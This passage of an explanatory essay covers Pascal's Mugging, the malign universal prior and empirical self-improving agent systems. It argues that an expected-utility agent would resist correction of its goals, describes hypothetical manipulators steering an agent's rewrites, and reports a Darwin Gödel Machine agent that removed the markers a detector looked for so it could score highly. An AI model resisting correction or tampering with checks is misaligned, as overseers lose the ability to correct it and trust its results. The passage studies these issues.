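Another idea is to give lower probabilities to larger threats. Yudkowsky objected that an event doesn't become less likely just because it would be terrible. Before the first atomic test, physicists had to calculate whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the number of people that would kill was no reason to think it impossible.

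The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for the lower probability. N people can't all have sole control over what happens to all the others, so the chance that a randomly chosen person has such control is at most around 1/N. This cancels the factor of N in the stakes. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. Someone in the thread noticed that the stranger could threaten a vast number of pigs instead of people. *Pascal's Muggle* avoids this problem by counting all the points in a network of causes and effects, whether or not they are people.

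M does not contain this penalty, so designers would have to change the prior to include it. As one commenter explained, the stranger can specify that all the victims know they are powerless. The agent then knows that it isn't one of them, and a short program still describes the scenario.

The penalty can make an agent impossible to persuade. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger promises to save a googolplex lives and, when the listener refuses, opens a fiery gap in the sky. The listener still refuses, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than anyone's senses could deliver. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, so the listener has to reject them too. A superintelligence with this prior could permanently hold a false theory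 of physics.

Yudkowsky's answer is that the agent can act sensibly even if its beliefs are odd. Suppose the stranger's story takes 300 bits to describe, apart from the leverage penalty, and the gap in the sky provides 310 bits of evidence. The expected number of lives saved is

N × (1/N) × 2^−300 × 2^310 = 2^10 = 1,024

The agent would pay five dollars for that, whatever N is, even though it would be practically certain that the stranger was lying. With only 20 bits of evidence, the expected number would be 2^−280, and it would refuse. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind unsatisfactory but knows of no better prior than one with both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty.

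*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary projects. For example, if a solution to global warming would affect a trillion future people, the prior chance that we can find it would be one in a trillion. This objection is weak, because about 40 bits of evidence offset odds of a trillion to one. By Yudkowsky's estimate, even discovering that we are among the few people whose choices affect a future of 10^80 lives takes only about 226 bits, and the eyes send the brain far more than that every second. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also makes a more serious objection. In an infinite universe, everybody could affect N people, so the counting argument would no longer work, and the penalty would be just another rule that designers had chosen for its results.

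### Bounding the utility function

A bound on utility solves de Blanc's problem. If no outcome is worth more than 20 billion units, a story with a probability of 10^−301 adds too little expected utility to matter. Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging*, added that the philosopher Vann McGee had proved that an agent with unbounded utility and infinitely many possible worlds will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Krishnaswami argued that a bound loses nothing, because one can replace any positive utility f with f/(f + 1), which stays below 1 and ranks all outcomes in the same order.

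Suppose the agent's utility is f/(f + 1), where f is the number of lives saved. Outcomes that are certain keep the same order as under f itself, but choices between gambles change. Saving one person has a utility of 1/2 and saving a billion has a utility of almost 1, so the agent would rather save one person for certain than take a 40 per cent chance of saving a billion. If designers use f/(f + 10 billion) instead, the agent takes the gamble. The constant determines how much risk the agent accepts, and the right value can't be derived from the mathematics.

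*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the same problem for an agent that seeks pleasure. Designers might base the limit on how much pleasure the agent can feel in a lifetime, but an upgrade could make its pleasures more intense or its life longer. If the limit is too low, the agent reaches it and has no reason to do anything more. With f/(f + 1), the agent never reaches the limit but becomes extremely cautious. After saving a billion people, it has only a billionth of a unit left to gain and nearly a whole unit to lose. It would refuse a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of losing those billion people, however many others it could save.

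A bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI with a general utility function also needs continuity, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. For example, suppose pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth nothing. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always worth more, so no policy is best. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the utility of each later step by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 and at most one unit per step, the total can't exceed 100. Someone has to choose the 0.99, which determines how much weight the agent gives the distant future.

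A convergent sum is also no evidence that the agent is safe. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), expected utility converges when the programs' fitness does, if average utility is a bounded, continuous function of fitness. Without the bound, even a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility towards minus infinity. The bound limits how much a catastrophe counts in the calculation but doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

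Dai proposed discounting each person's value by the amount of information needed to pick that person out of the universe. Picking out one person among 2^100 takes about 100 bits, so each would count for 2^−100, and all of them together for about one. The stakes could then never grow large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Yudkowsky asked whether a giant arrow in orbit pointing at him would make his life more valuable, since a simple program could then find him. Dai replied that the arrow would raise the value of his neighbours almost as much. This doesn't explain why an arrow should make anyone matter more, and Dai was also sceptical of the proposal.

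### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest repair is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* shows how to exploit this. Suppose someone ignores all probabilities of 1/20 or less. You offer them a game in which you roll a twenty-sided die, pay them a penny on any roll from 1 to 19, and take everything they own on a 20. They think losing is impossible, so they keep playing until they lose. The same game works against a smaller threshold if the die has more sides.

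A self-improving agent that ignored risks of one in a billion would accept a billion rewrites that each carried that risk, even though together they would probably ruin it.

The rule also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Any exact sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/1,048,576. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would ignore every sequence, although one of them is certain to occur. It could group sequences before applying the threshold, but then its decisions would depend on the grouping, which designers would also have to specify.

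### Whether anyone can avoid setting parameters by hand

Konrad's reply is correct, since an agent with nothing built in would do nothing. The universal prior M also depends on a choice made by hand, because designers have to choose its reference machine. If the argument against hand-set parameters ruled out every arbitrary choice, it would rule out M too.

Pascal's Mugging is a case where the elegant design fails. An agent that combines M with an unbounded utility function has no threshold, ceiling or time penalty, so the stranger can exploit it. Yudkowsky's preferred prior adds a leverage penalty to M. He justifies the penalty by an argument about how many people can control the fate of how many others, rather than by the agent's good behaviour in tests. His objection to hacks is therefore better understood as a demand for a reason that should still apply in untested situations. A number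 set by hand can meet this demand, and simplicity alone does not guarantee that a formula will.

The argument also applies only weakly to parameters whose effects the agent can measure. If designers give the agent too little memory for some task, it will notice the poor results and allocate more, because doing so serves its existing goals. Mistakes are more dangerous in numbers that determine what counts as a good result, or how likely the agent thinks an irreversible disaster is before it has any relevant evidence. Designers can't rely on the agent to correct these numbers later, because it will use the same numbers to judge them.

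*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers giving an AI many examples of patches so that it learns the general rule behind them and can infer patches that nobody wrote down. This might reduce the number of rules designers have to state exactly. The post also considers whether an AI could learn enough from the examples, rather than just learning to manipulate the people who provide them.

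The remaining premise is that a powerful AI would refuse to let people patch it. Hand-set numbers would be less dangerous in an AI built to accept correction, because people could revise them, as they do in ordinary software. But the reasoning in Everitt and colleagues' model suggests that an agent would not accept correction by default. The foresight that keeps the agent from corrupting its own goals also gives it a reason to stop others from correcting them. If it expects 100 units of utility from keeping its present utility function and only 20, by the same function, if people replace it, it would give up as much as 80 units to prevent the replacement.

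Designers would therefore have to make the agent want to accept correction, and a simple penalty can fail to do this, as in the story of the shutdown button. If they succeeded, the agent would protect this goal when it rewrote itself, as it would any other. People would still have to recognise a badly set parameter, which may be hard if the agent sees nothing wrong, as in Dai's story of the black boxes. They would also have to correct the agent before it did something irreversible. This would be easy if its first visible mistake were to hand five dollars to a stranger, but that first mistake could itself be irreversible.

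## Hypotheses in the prior that could manipulate the agent

The stranger in Pascal's Mugging threatens the agent openly. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior M may contain manipulators that are harder to notice. Some short programs describe whole universes in which reasoning beings may arise. If these beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using M, they could make their universe output accurate predictions for a long time, then a false one when an important decision depended on it. Christiano called a prior with this flaw "malign". Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

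The outputs of the beings' programs depend on what the beings decide, much as a chess program's move depends on its calculations. Their decisions don't change M, which is a fixed mathematical object.

Xu compares the situation to an invented programming language that ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to type the one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python, repeating each character ten times, and then put the real program in the quotes. No safety feature of the invented language would affect the quoted program. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, rather than simulate the person directly.

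### From a simple universe to a false prediction

The argument requires universes that produce intelligent life and take few bits to specify. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that determines which cell to output and how often. With the shortest implementation, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes.

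The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. The smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, but nobody knows whether any pattern in an 8 × 8 square leads to intelligent life. A short program could instead fill an enormous grid with the binary digits of pi, which would give life many more chances to start.

The inhabitants also need a motive. If they discover that their universe has simple laws, they can infer that their actions affect what short programs output, and therefore the predictions of anyone who uses M. Xu suggests that they could gain resources in other universes this way, or get someone there to write and run a program that contains them. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), objects that they would have to care a great deal about universes they can't reach, which may be a philosophical mistake. But the motive can be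 rare. If one civilisation in a thousand has it, picking out a universe with such a civilisation takes only about ten more bits.

The inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program outputs, so they have to guess. They could rank the possible output rules by simplicity, take control of the places that the simplest rules would read, and write the same message in many of those places. This would fail for some simple rules. A rule that reads a cell from the first moment produces a long output before life exists, and a rule that reads a cell at every tick may be too fast for any machine to control.

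Xu reports Christiano's reply that honest hypotheses face the same difficulty. Few simple rules for reading our universe will output the pixels of one particular camera, starting when somebody switches it on. The inhabitants only need to control a channel that takes fewer bits to describe than the camera does. Xu adds that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a rule that starts late may not need many extra bits. Wyeth is less sure, and thinks life would probably have to evolve fairly quickly.

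### A budget in bits

The last premise is that the manipulators' programs have at least as much weight as the honest hypothesis, which describes our physics and the place where the agent's data originate. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the budget below is only illustrative. Its location term is the number of bits needed to pick one cubic metre and one second out of the volume and age of the observable universe. For the manipulators' universe, it uses Xu's figure of 16 bytes.

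| Part of the description | Honest hypothesis | Manipulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple universe with an output rule | – | 128 |
| Inhabitants who try, and who control that output | – | 30 |
| Our physics and starting conditions | 400 | 370 |
| Location of the agent's sensor | 330 | – |
| How to read data from the sensor | 70 | – |
| Choice of this decision among their targets | – | 40 |
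| Total | 800 bits | 568 bits |

Our physics appears in both columns because the manipulators have to choose our universe from all those they could target. Specifying it takes them slightly fewer bits because they can ignore universes where nobody makes decisions with this version of M. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. They also see in their simulation what data the agent receives, so they don't need to describe the sensor. They only have to specify the decision, and 40 bits are enough to pick one out of a trillion decisions.

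The table has no entry for the switch from true predictions to false ones. Xu argues that the switch doesn't make the program longer, because the inhabitants think of the lie themselves and the program doesn't have to contain it.

With these figures, the manipulators' hypothesis is 232 bits shorter, so it has about 10^70 times as much weight. More data won't change the ratio as long as both hypotheses predict correctly. The bits needed to describe our physics nearly cancel, so the outcome depends on whether describing the agent's sensor takes more bits than describing the manipulators' universe. Wyeth reduces the problem to nearly the same comparison. If the other figures stay the same, the honest hypothesis has more weight when the manipulators' universe takes more than 360 bits, or 45 bytes, to describe. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes therefore allows either result.

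Xu considers even 1,000 bytes small compared with the roughly one million bytes of observations an agent would have before an important decision. But the honest hypothesis can also be far shorter than the data it explains, so this comparison doesn't show that the manipulators have an advantage.

An honest program could also save bits on location by describing our physics, then searching for a place where someone is using M to make an important decision. In the budget above, it would beat the manipulators if it could define such a decision, and find the data that feed into it, in fewer than 128 bits. Wyeth similarly argues that if a program could include a definition of intelligence, it could point to the agent without simulating another universe. The manipulators have an advantage only if it takes less code to evolve minds that can recognise an important decision than to define one.

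In an exchange that Wyeth quotes, Dai gives a version that doesn't need a simpler universe. In it, a civilisation with our laws of physics builds a trillion full-scale copies of our planet, with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. Each copy takes about as many bits to pick out as the original, so together they have about a trillion times its weight. After altering events in one copy, the civilisation can replace it with a fresh one, so the copies as a group don't lose weight over time. Wyeth doubts the factor of a trillion and adds that the hypothesis must specify when the interference happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the agent should gradually expect less interference, although the possibility could influence it for many years.

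### Competition and simulated decisions

Different manipulators might want different things, so their influence could cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with length that the simplest universe may dominate any given decision. Even if 100 universes had equal weight, each could have a 1 per cent chance of interfering, which would avoid most conflicts at a penalty of about seven bits. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), adds that manipulators with different goals would all benefit if the agent handed power to an AI that estimated what the manipulators want and then served them.

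One commenter doubted that anybody could estimate this, since beings with almost any goal would want more influence. If so, manipulators would struggle to steer the agent in a consistent direction, but they could still ruin its predictions. If two manipulators with equal weight predicted opposite outcomes, M would assign each outcome a probability of 50 per cent just when the agent needed an answer.

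Matolcsi's main claim is that the argument doesn't depend on M. Suppose people ask a superintelligent predictor whether they should fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. They want to know which choice their president will approve of in ten years. The predictor reasons that other civilisations could simulate millions of moments like this one using few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It guesses that the simulators favour the aliens and will show it an approving president only if the people accept the demands. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of accepting them.

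Matolcsi's remedy is to ask for expected values instead of probabilities, since a decision in a small simulation affects much less than the same decision in the real world. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and a certain rewrite would gain 1 unit of utility there but lose a million units in the real world. The rewrite's expected utility is 0.999 − 0.001 × 1,000,000, or about −999, so the agent refuses it. But this only works when the odds are moderate. At the budget's odds of 10^70 to one, the loss in the real world would have to be about 10^70 times the gain in the simulation, and a bounded utility function could rule that out. The remedy also fails for AIXI, which values the rewards it receives wherever they come from.

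Wyeth used to think that M was reasoning correctly, because an agent that is probably in a simulation should believe that it is. Wyeth partly changed position after recognising that M's prior does not assume that M runs on a computer. The prior does not favour data from a predictor's sensor over data from the inside of a star, so the honest hypothesis must include the full description of the sensor's location. An agent that knew it was a physical machine making predictions would find its location less surprising.

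Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in a review of Xu's post. Kosoy thinks the weakness affects any agent that favours simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of civilisation other universes contain. A robust defence would probably require no longer treating the agent as separate from the world, which gives designers another reason to prefer hypotheses that include the agent.

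### Speed and approximation

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks how the manipulators could know what the agent will do. They can influence M, but because they live inside a program, they can't calculate M or exactly simulate an agent that uses it. They can predict an agent that uses a computable substitute, but the agent's designers will probably have chosen one that favours fast programs. A program that has to evolve a civilisation first is extremely slow, so the manipulators couldn't influence that agent.

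The manipulators would also have trouble simulating themselves, because a full simulation of the agent would include the agent's simulation of their universe, which would include their simulation of the agent, and so on. Each level would run more slowly than the one above it, so by the time the manipulators saw which output the agent was using, their universe would already have produced it.

One commenter replied with an analogy to ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess what will win the government's trust without building a copy of the government, and the manipulators could reason about the agent in similarly general terms. They could also simulate our universe up to the agent's first use of M without having to calculate M. Xu adds that the manipulators could use the same simulations to influence many universes, which would make the effort more worthwhile.

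Commenters on nostalgebraist's post also discussed reflective oracles, which allow consistent predictions in such loops. One commenter thought that the manipulators could then send only random noise, as when players of Matching Pennies choose at random. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions were consistent with the oracle's predictions, the oracle would have conveyed 99 bits of information. Nobody in the discussion produced a formal model that settles the question.

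A speed penalty would reduce the manipulators' weight. If weight is inversely proportional to running time, they lose their 232-bit lead if their program takes more than 2^232 times as long as the honest one. But the honest hypothesis also simulates a universe, so a strong penalty would eliminate both in favour of fast programs that use shortcuts to predict the data. Some of these fast programs could also have goals. Xu cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may work by searching for another program. A quick search may stop at a program that isn't as fast as possible, and that program could use the extra time to pursue its own goals.

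Crude approximations of M are probably safe from simulated civilisations. With the earlier limit of 100 bits per program, AIXItl could not include Xu's 128-bit universe. A more capable agent could face the problem without running any such program, because Matolcsi's predictor only has to reason about who might be simulating it. The danger would then grow as the agent became more intelligent, and tests on early versions would not reveal it.

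One commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the problem affects only agents that blindly accept what a built-in module tells them about which universe they are in, and that an AI that grew out of a trained language model could dismiss such hypotheses, as people do. The argument's defenders are also cautious about its practical importance. Xu accepts that it may not matter because M is so hard to compute, Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems with predictors to matter first, and Wyeth guesses that M probably isn't malign in practice. The debate has taken place mainly in forum posts. LessWrong's index page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten of them, the newest from April 2025.

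### False predictions about a rewrite

Xu gives "what program should be written and executed next?" as a contrived example of a decision that manipulators would want to influence. A self-improving agent makes this decision every time it rewrites itself, and a manipulator has to succeed in only one of those rewrites.

The log-loss bound does not prevent this. In the budget, M's log loss can exceed the honest hypothesis's by up to 800 bits. That is enough for about 80 events to occur after M gave each a probability of only 1/1,024, and the manipulators could make these errors on the most important rewrites. A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that a similar bound makes a time-limited form of Solomonoff induction behave well. Another replied that a predictor with its own goals can stay well within the bound and choose when to be wrong.

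A false prediction eliminates a hypothesis only after the agent has seen the result. If the manipulators persuade the agent to install code that serves them, that code is already in control by the time the data contradict their prediction. If they persuade it to reject a safe upgrade by predicting that the upgrade would destroy it, the agent never tests the prediction, and the false belief can last forever, as with the dogmatic prior. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post imagines a hypothesis that predicts a physical catastrophe within five minutes unless the agent takes certain actions, which also rewrite its utility function. If the agent takes them, it never tests the prediction and ends up with the manipulators' goals.

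The agent could ignore manipulators as a policy, giving them no reason to try. But as a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, the agent needs beliefs to recognise when the policy applies, and predictions from manipulators look like any other beliefs. Xu considers letting precise historical data determine the reference machine, which would make it hard for manipulators to work out which version of M the agent will use. In the budget, they would lose the 30 bits they save by targeting one version, which is far less than their lead.

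Designers could also make the agent try each rewrite on an isolated copy first. A manipulator that lied about the result would lose its weight before the original agent changed its code. But a manipulator that could distinguish the trial from the real installation would predict the trial correctly and lie only about the installation.

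## What self-improving systems use in practice

Builders of self-improving systems already test rewrites on isolated copies, but they do not use the universal prior M to predict the results. Other researchers have tried to build programs that approximate M's predictions. Some argue that ordinary language models, the neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, already do this.

### Context trees and networks trained on random programs

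In 2011, Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures, mostly those that follow from the actions that look best so far. It also uses context tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. The number of bits it uses can depend on their values, up to a maximum depth. Each branch ends in a probability based on how often a 1 has followed that context. There are 5 such trees with a depth of at most two and about 2 × 10^45 with a depth of at most eight. Context tree weighting averages the predictions of all the trees exactly, giving simpler trees more weight. Because the trees share contexts, this takes only nine updates per bit at a maximum depth of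 eight. The average has the same kind of log-loss guarantee as M, but only relative to context trees.

MC-AIXI-CTW learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. In Pac-Man, it saw only part of the maze and received just 16 bits of observation per step. The designers set the tree depth and planning distance by hand for each game.

Context trees are a poor substitute for programs when data are scarce. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) chose 48 target programs from a list of 11,250, showed several predictors the first 16 bits of each program's output, and scored their predictions of the next 64 bits.

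| Predictor | Correct guesses | Programs identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting, depth 8 | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Small neural network trained on the 16 bits | 54.4% | 0% |
| Listed programs that fit, weighted by length | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Listed programs that fit, weighted equally | 74.8% | 16.7% |

The last two predictors had a large advantage because their list included the right answer. Equal weights did better than Solomonoff's preference for short programs, but this is weak evidence against that preference. Weighting by length works best when short programs are more common, and the test drew equal numbers of targets from four families of programs.

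In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to imitate M directly. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. Strings appear in this data roughly in proportion to their probability under M. For data drawn from M, M's own predictions have the lowest expected log loss, so a network with unlimited capacity and training would converge on M.

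The real networks were trained on short sequences generated by programs with limited time and memory. Larger networks predicted better and transferred some of what they learned to other kinds of sequences. But any particular 30-bit program comes up about once in a billion random draws, so a network has to generalise to most programs of that length without having seen them. Grau-Moya and colleagues also had to choose the universal machine, the network design and the limits.

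### Whether language models approximate the universal prior

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to lower its log loss on a large body of text. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that this training approximates M, and that the trained model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument turns the model into a set of programs:

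1. A standard method called arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress a text x. If the model gives x a probability of 2^−300, the compressed text takes about 300 bits.
2. A program made up of the model, the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed can reproduce x and then continue it by sampling from the model.
3. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x).
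4. M counts these programs along with all the others, so M̄(x) is at most M(x). Lowering the model's loss on x shortens the compressed text, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

The inequality in step 4 is correct, but it holds for any prediction program. If we replace the language model with a program that gives every bit probability 1/2, M̄(x) is still at most M(x). This is an instance of Sterkenburg's objection that even a very poor predictor can count as an approximation of M.

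The inequality also does little to constrain predictions, which depend on the ratio of two values of M. If the model's programs contribute a thousandth of M(x), the programs that contribute the rest could favour a different next word. Wan and Mei calculate the ratio for M̄ and get the model's own prediction multiplied by a factor that is the same for every word and so disappears after rescaling. They then treat this ratio as an approximation of the ratio for M, but the inequality gives no reason to think the two are close.

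The argument also depends on a convenient reference machine. A model with ten billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits, and including those bits in every program would divide M̄(x) by 2^(160 billion). Wan and Mei avoid this by building the parameters into the machine. The theory allows this, but the machine then contains everything the model learned in training, so the resulting prior reflects the training text.

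Wan and Mei also tested an idea suggested by their theory, that a model should learn most from examples it predicts badly. They put ten examples of a classification task in the prompts of four small models. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was higher, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points, with examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability than with examples whose correct label it had given a high probability. Many theories of learning predict that surprising examples are more informative, so this result does little to support the connection with M.

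Zenil argues that training for low log loss does not produce a Solomonoff predictor, because the loss measures how well a model fits the text and gives no extra weight to short programs. A network might still learn to prefer short programs, but the objective doesn't guarantee it. A revised version of the paper reports a test of 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of three digits.

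The test compares language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a very simple predictor that estimates each digit's probability from how often that digit has appeared so far. By dominance, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can lose at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits more than the code on any sequence. After 24 digits, every language model had exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. On those sequences, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

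The limit of 3.32 bits comes from the arbitrary weight of 0.10. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 2^−13 could fall 13 bits behind without violating dominance, so the important question is whether the gap stops growing. In longer runs of 256 digits, it levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit and kept growing for three others. Those other three show no sign of the guarantee that makes M attractive. But the researchers considered only the probabilities the models gave to digits, which meant discarding up to 83 per cent of the total for one model. The models were also much smaller than the most capable ones, so the results don't settle how a frontier model predicts in ordinary use.

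Zenil is right that a model with low loss doesn't necessarily have M's guarantee. The revised paper accepts Wan and Mei's construction as a way to build a computable substitute for M, and rejects only the stronger claim that training alone brings a model close to M.

### Whether a model can improve on its own output

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Zenil also argued that a model can't keep improving by training on its own text. Suppose a share α of the training data in each round is real and the rest comes from the current model. Zenil argued that as α approaches zero, two kinds of damage become inevitable. Rare events disappear, because a finite sample misses some of them and the next model is trained without them. The model's average output also drifts at random, because too little real data remains to correct the drift.

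An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand model outputs. If the next model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, the event can't return without outside data. Overall diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls much more slowly. With N examples per round, it is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round, so it takes about 693 rounds to halve if N is a thousand and about 693,000 if N is a million.

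The revised paper withdraws the claim that a share of real data that shrinks towards zero always leads to collapse. If a model can reproduce its training mixture exactly, each round multiplies its remaining error by 1 − α, where α is the share of real data in that round. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, real data makes up only 0.1 per cent of the mixture by round 999, but the error has fallen to a thousandth of its original size. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error never goes away. This calculation leaves out new sampling errors. If each round adds an error of constant size, the drift that Zenil described does grow as α shrinks. Larger samples, or keeping old data instead of replacing it, would reduce the drift.

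Both versions of the argument apply to a model that learns to imitate its own output with no check on quality. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its attempts. In ten independent attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution. If a reliable program can identify the correct solutions, training on them can improve the model, even though the model wrote every example. The January version accepted this for games, where the rules decide who won, but argued that open-ended language has no perfect checker and that a model would learn to exploit an imperfect one. The revised version also counts performance tests for code, proof checkers and physical experiments as outside signals.

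A small experiment in the revised paper compares learning with and without such a signal. A program-search system saw eight bits of a hidden sequence and then added one bit in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, it finished with 53.8 per cent accuracy on later bits. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when it added true bits from random positions, and 100 per cent when it chose the positions it was least sure about. In all three cases its current hypothesis fitted every bit it had accepted, so that fit did not show whether it was improving. Choosing which data to collect let the system find the hidden program in about five rounds instead of seven, which is a more useful result for a self-improving agent than the unsurprising benefit of true data.

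### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that rewrites its own code and uses tests as its outside signal, in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

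1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

All the agents in a run use the same language models, whose parameters never change. The system improves only the code around the models, such as tools and working methods. For example, it learned to view selected lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The two tests were SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The table compares the starting agent with the best one after 80 rounds.

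| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, after a switch to the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvements carried over to unfamiliar tasks and to another language model, so the system did more than memorise its tests. But when Zhang and colleagues used the full set of Polyglot tasks instead of 50, the score fell from 38.0 to 30.7 per cent, and about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Picking the best of 80 agents on 50 tasks favours agents that were lucky on those tasks, so an agent that adopted rewrites on such evidence would regularly overestimate their benefit.

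Two comparisons show what self-improvement and the archive contributed. In one, the starting agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not lead to better modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system always built on its latest working version, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. The archive let the system recover from bad changes. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored lower than their parents.

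Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in these runs. But in a separate experiment, they asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Sakana AI, whose researchers took part in the project, reported that one agent scored highly without solving the problem. It removed the markers that the detection code looked for, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers could see this because the archive records every change.

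### Successors and related systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, the later Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45 per cent and its offspring average 35, while another scores 40 and its offspring average 48. A search based only on the agents' own scores would favour the first, but the second is the more promising parent. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

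The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the rules that maintain its archive and choose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also edit their procedure for self-modification. This removes a limit on improvement, but a bad rewrite could then affect how the system makes all its later ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest documented case of AI improving AI is the research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of improvement there has about doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI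 use. They found that scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests put the total acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

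Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. People set such thresholds by hand, and even evaluators with access to internal data could not be sure whether the models had crossed this one.

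### Zenil's forecast and the record of 2026

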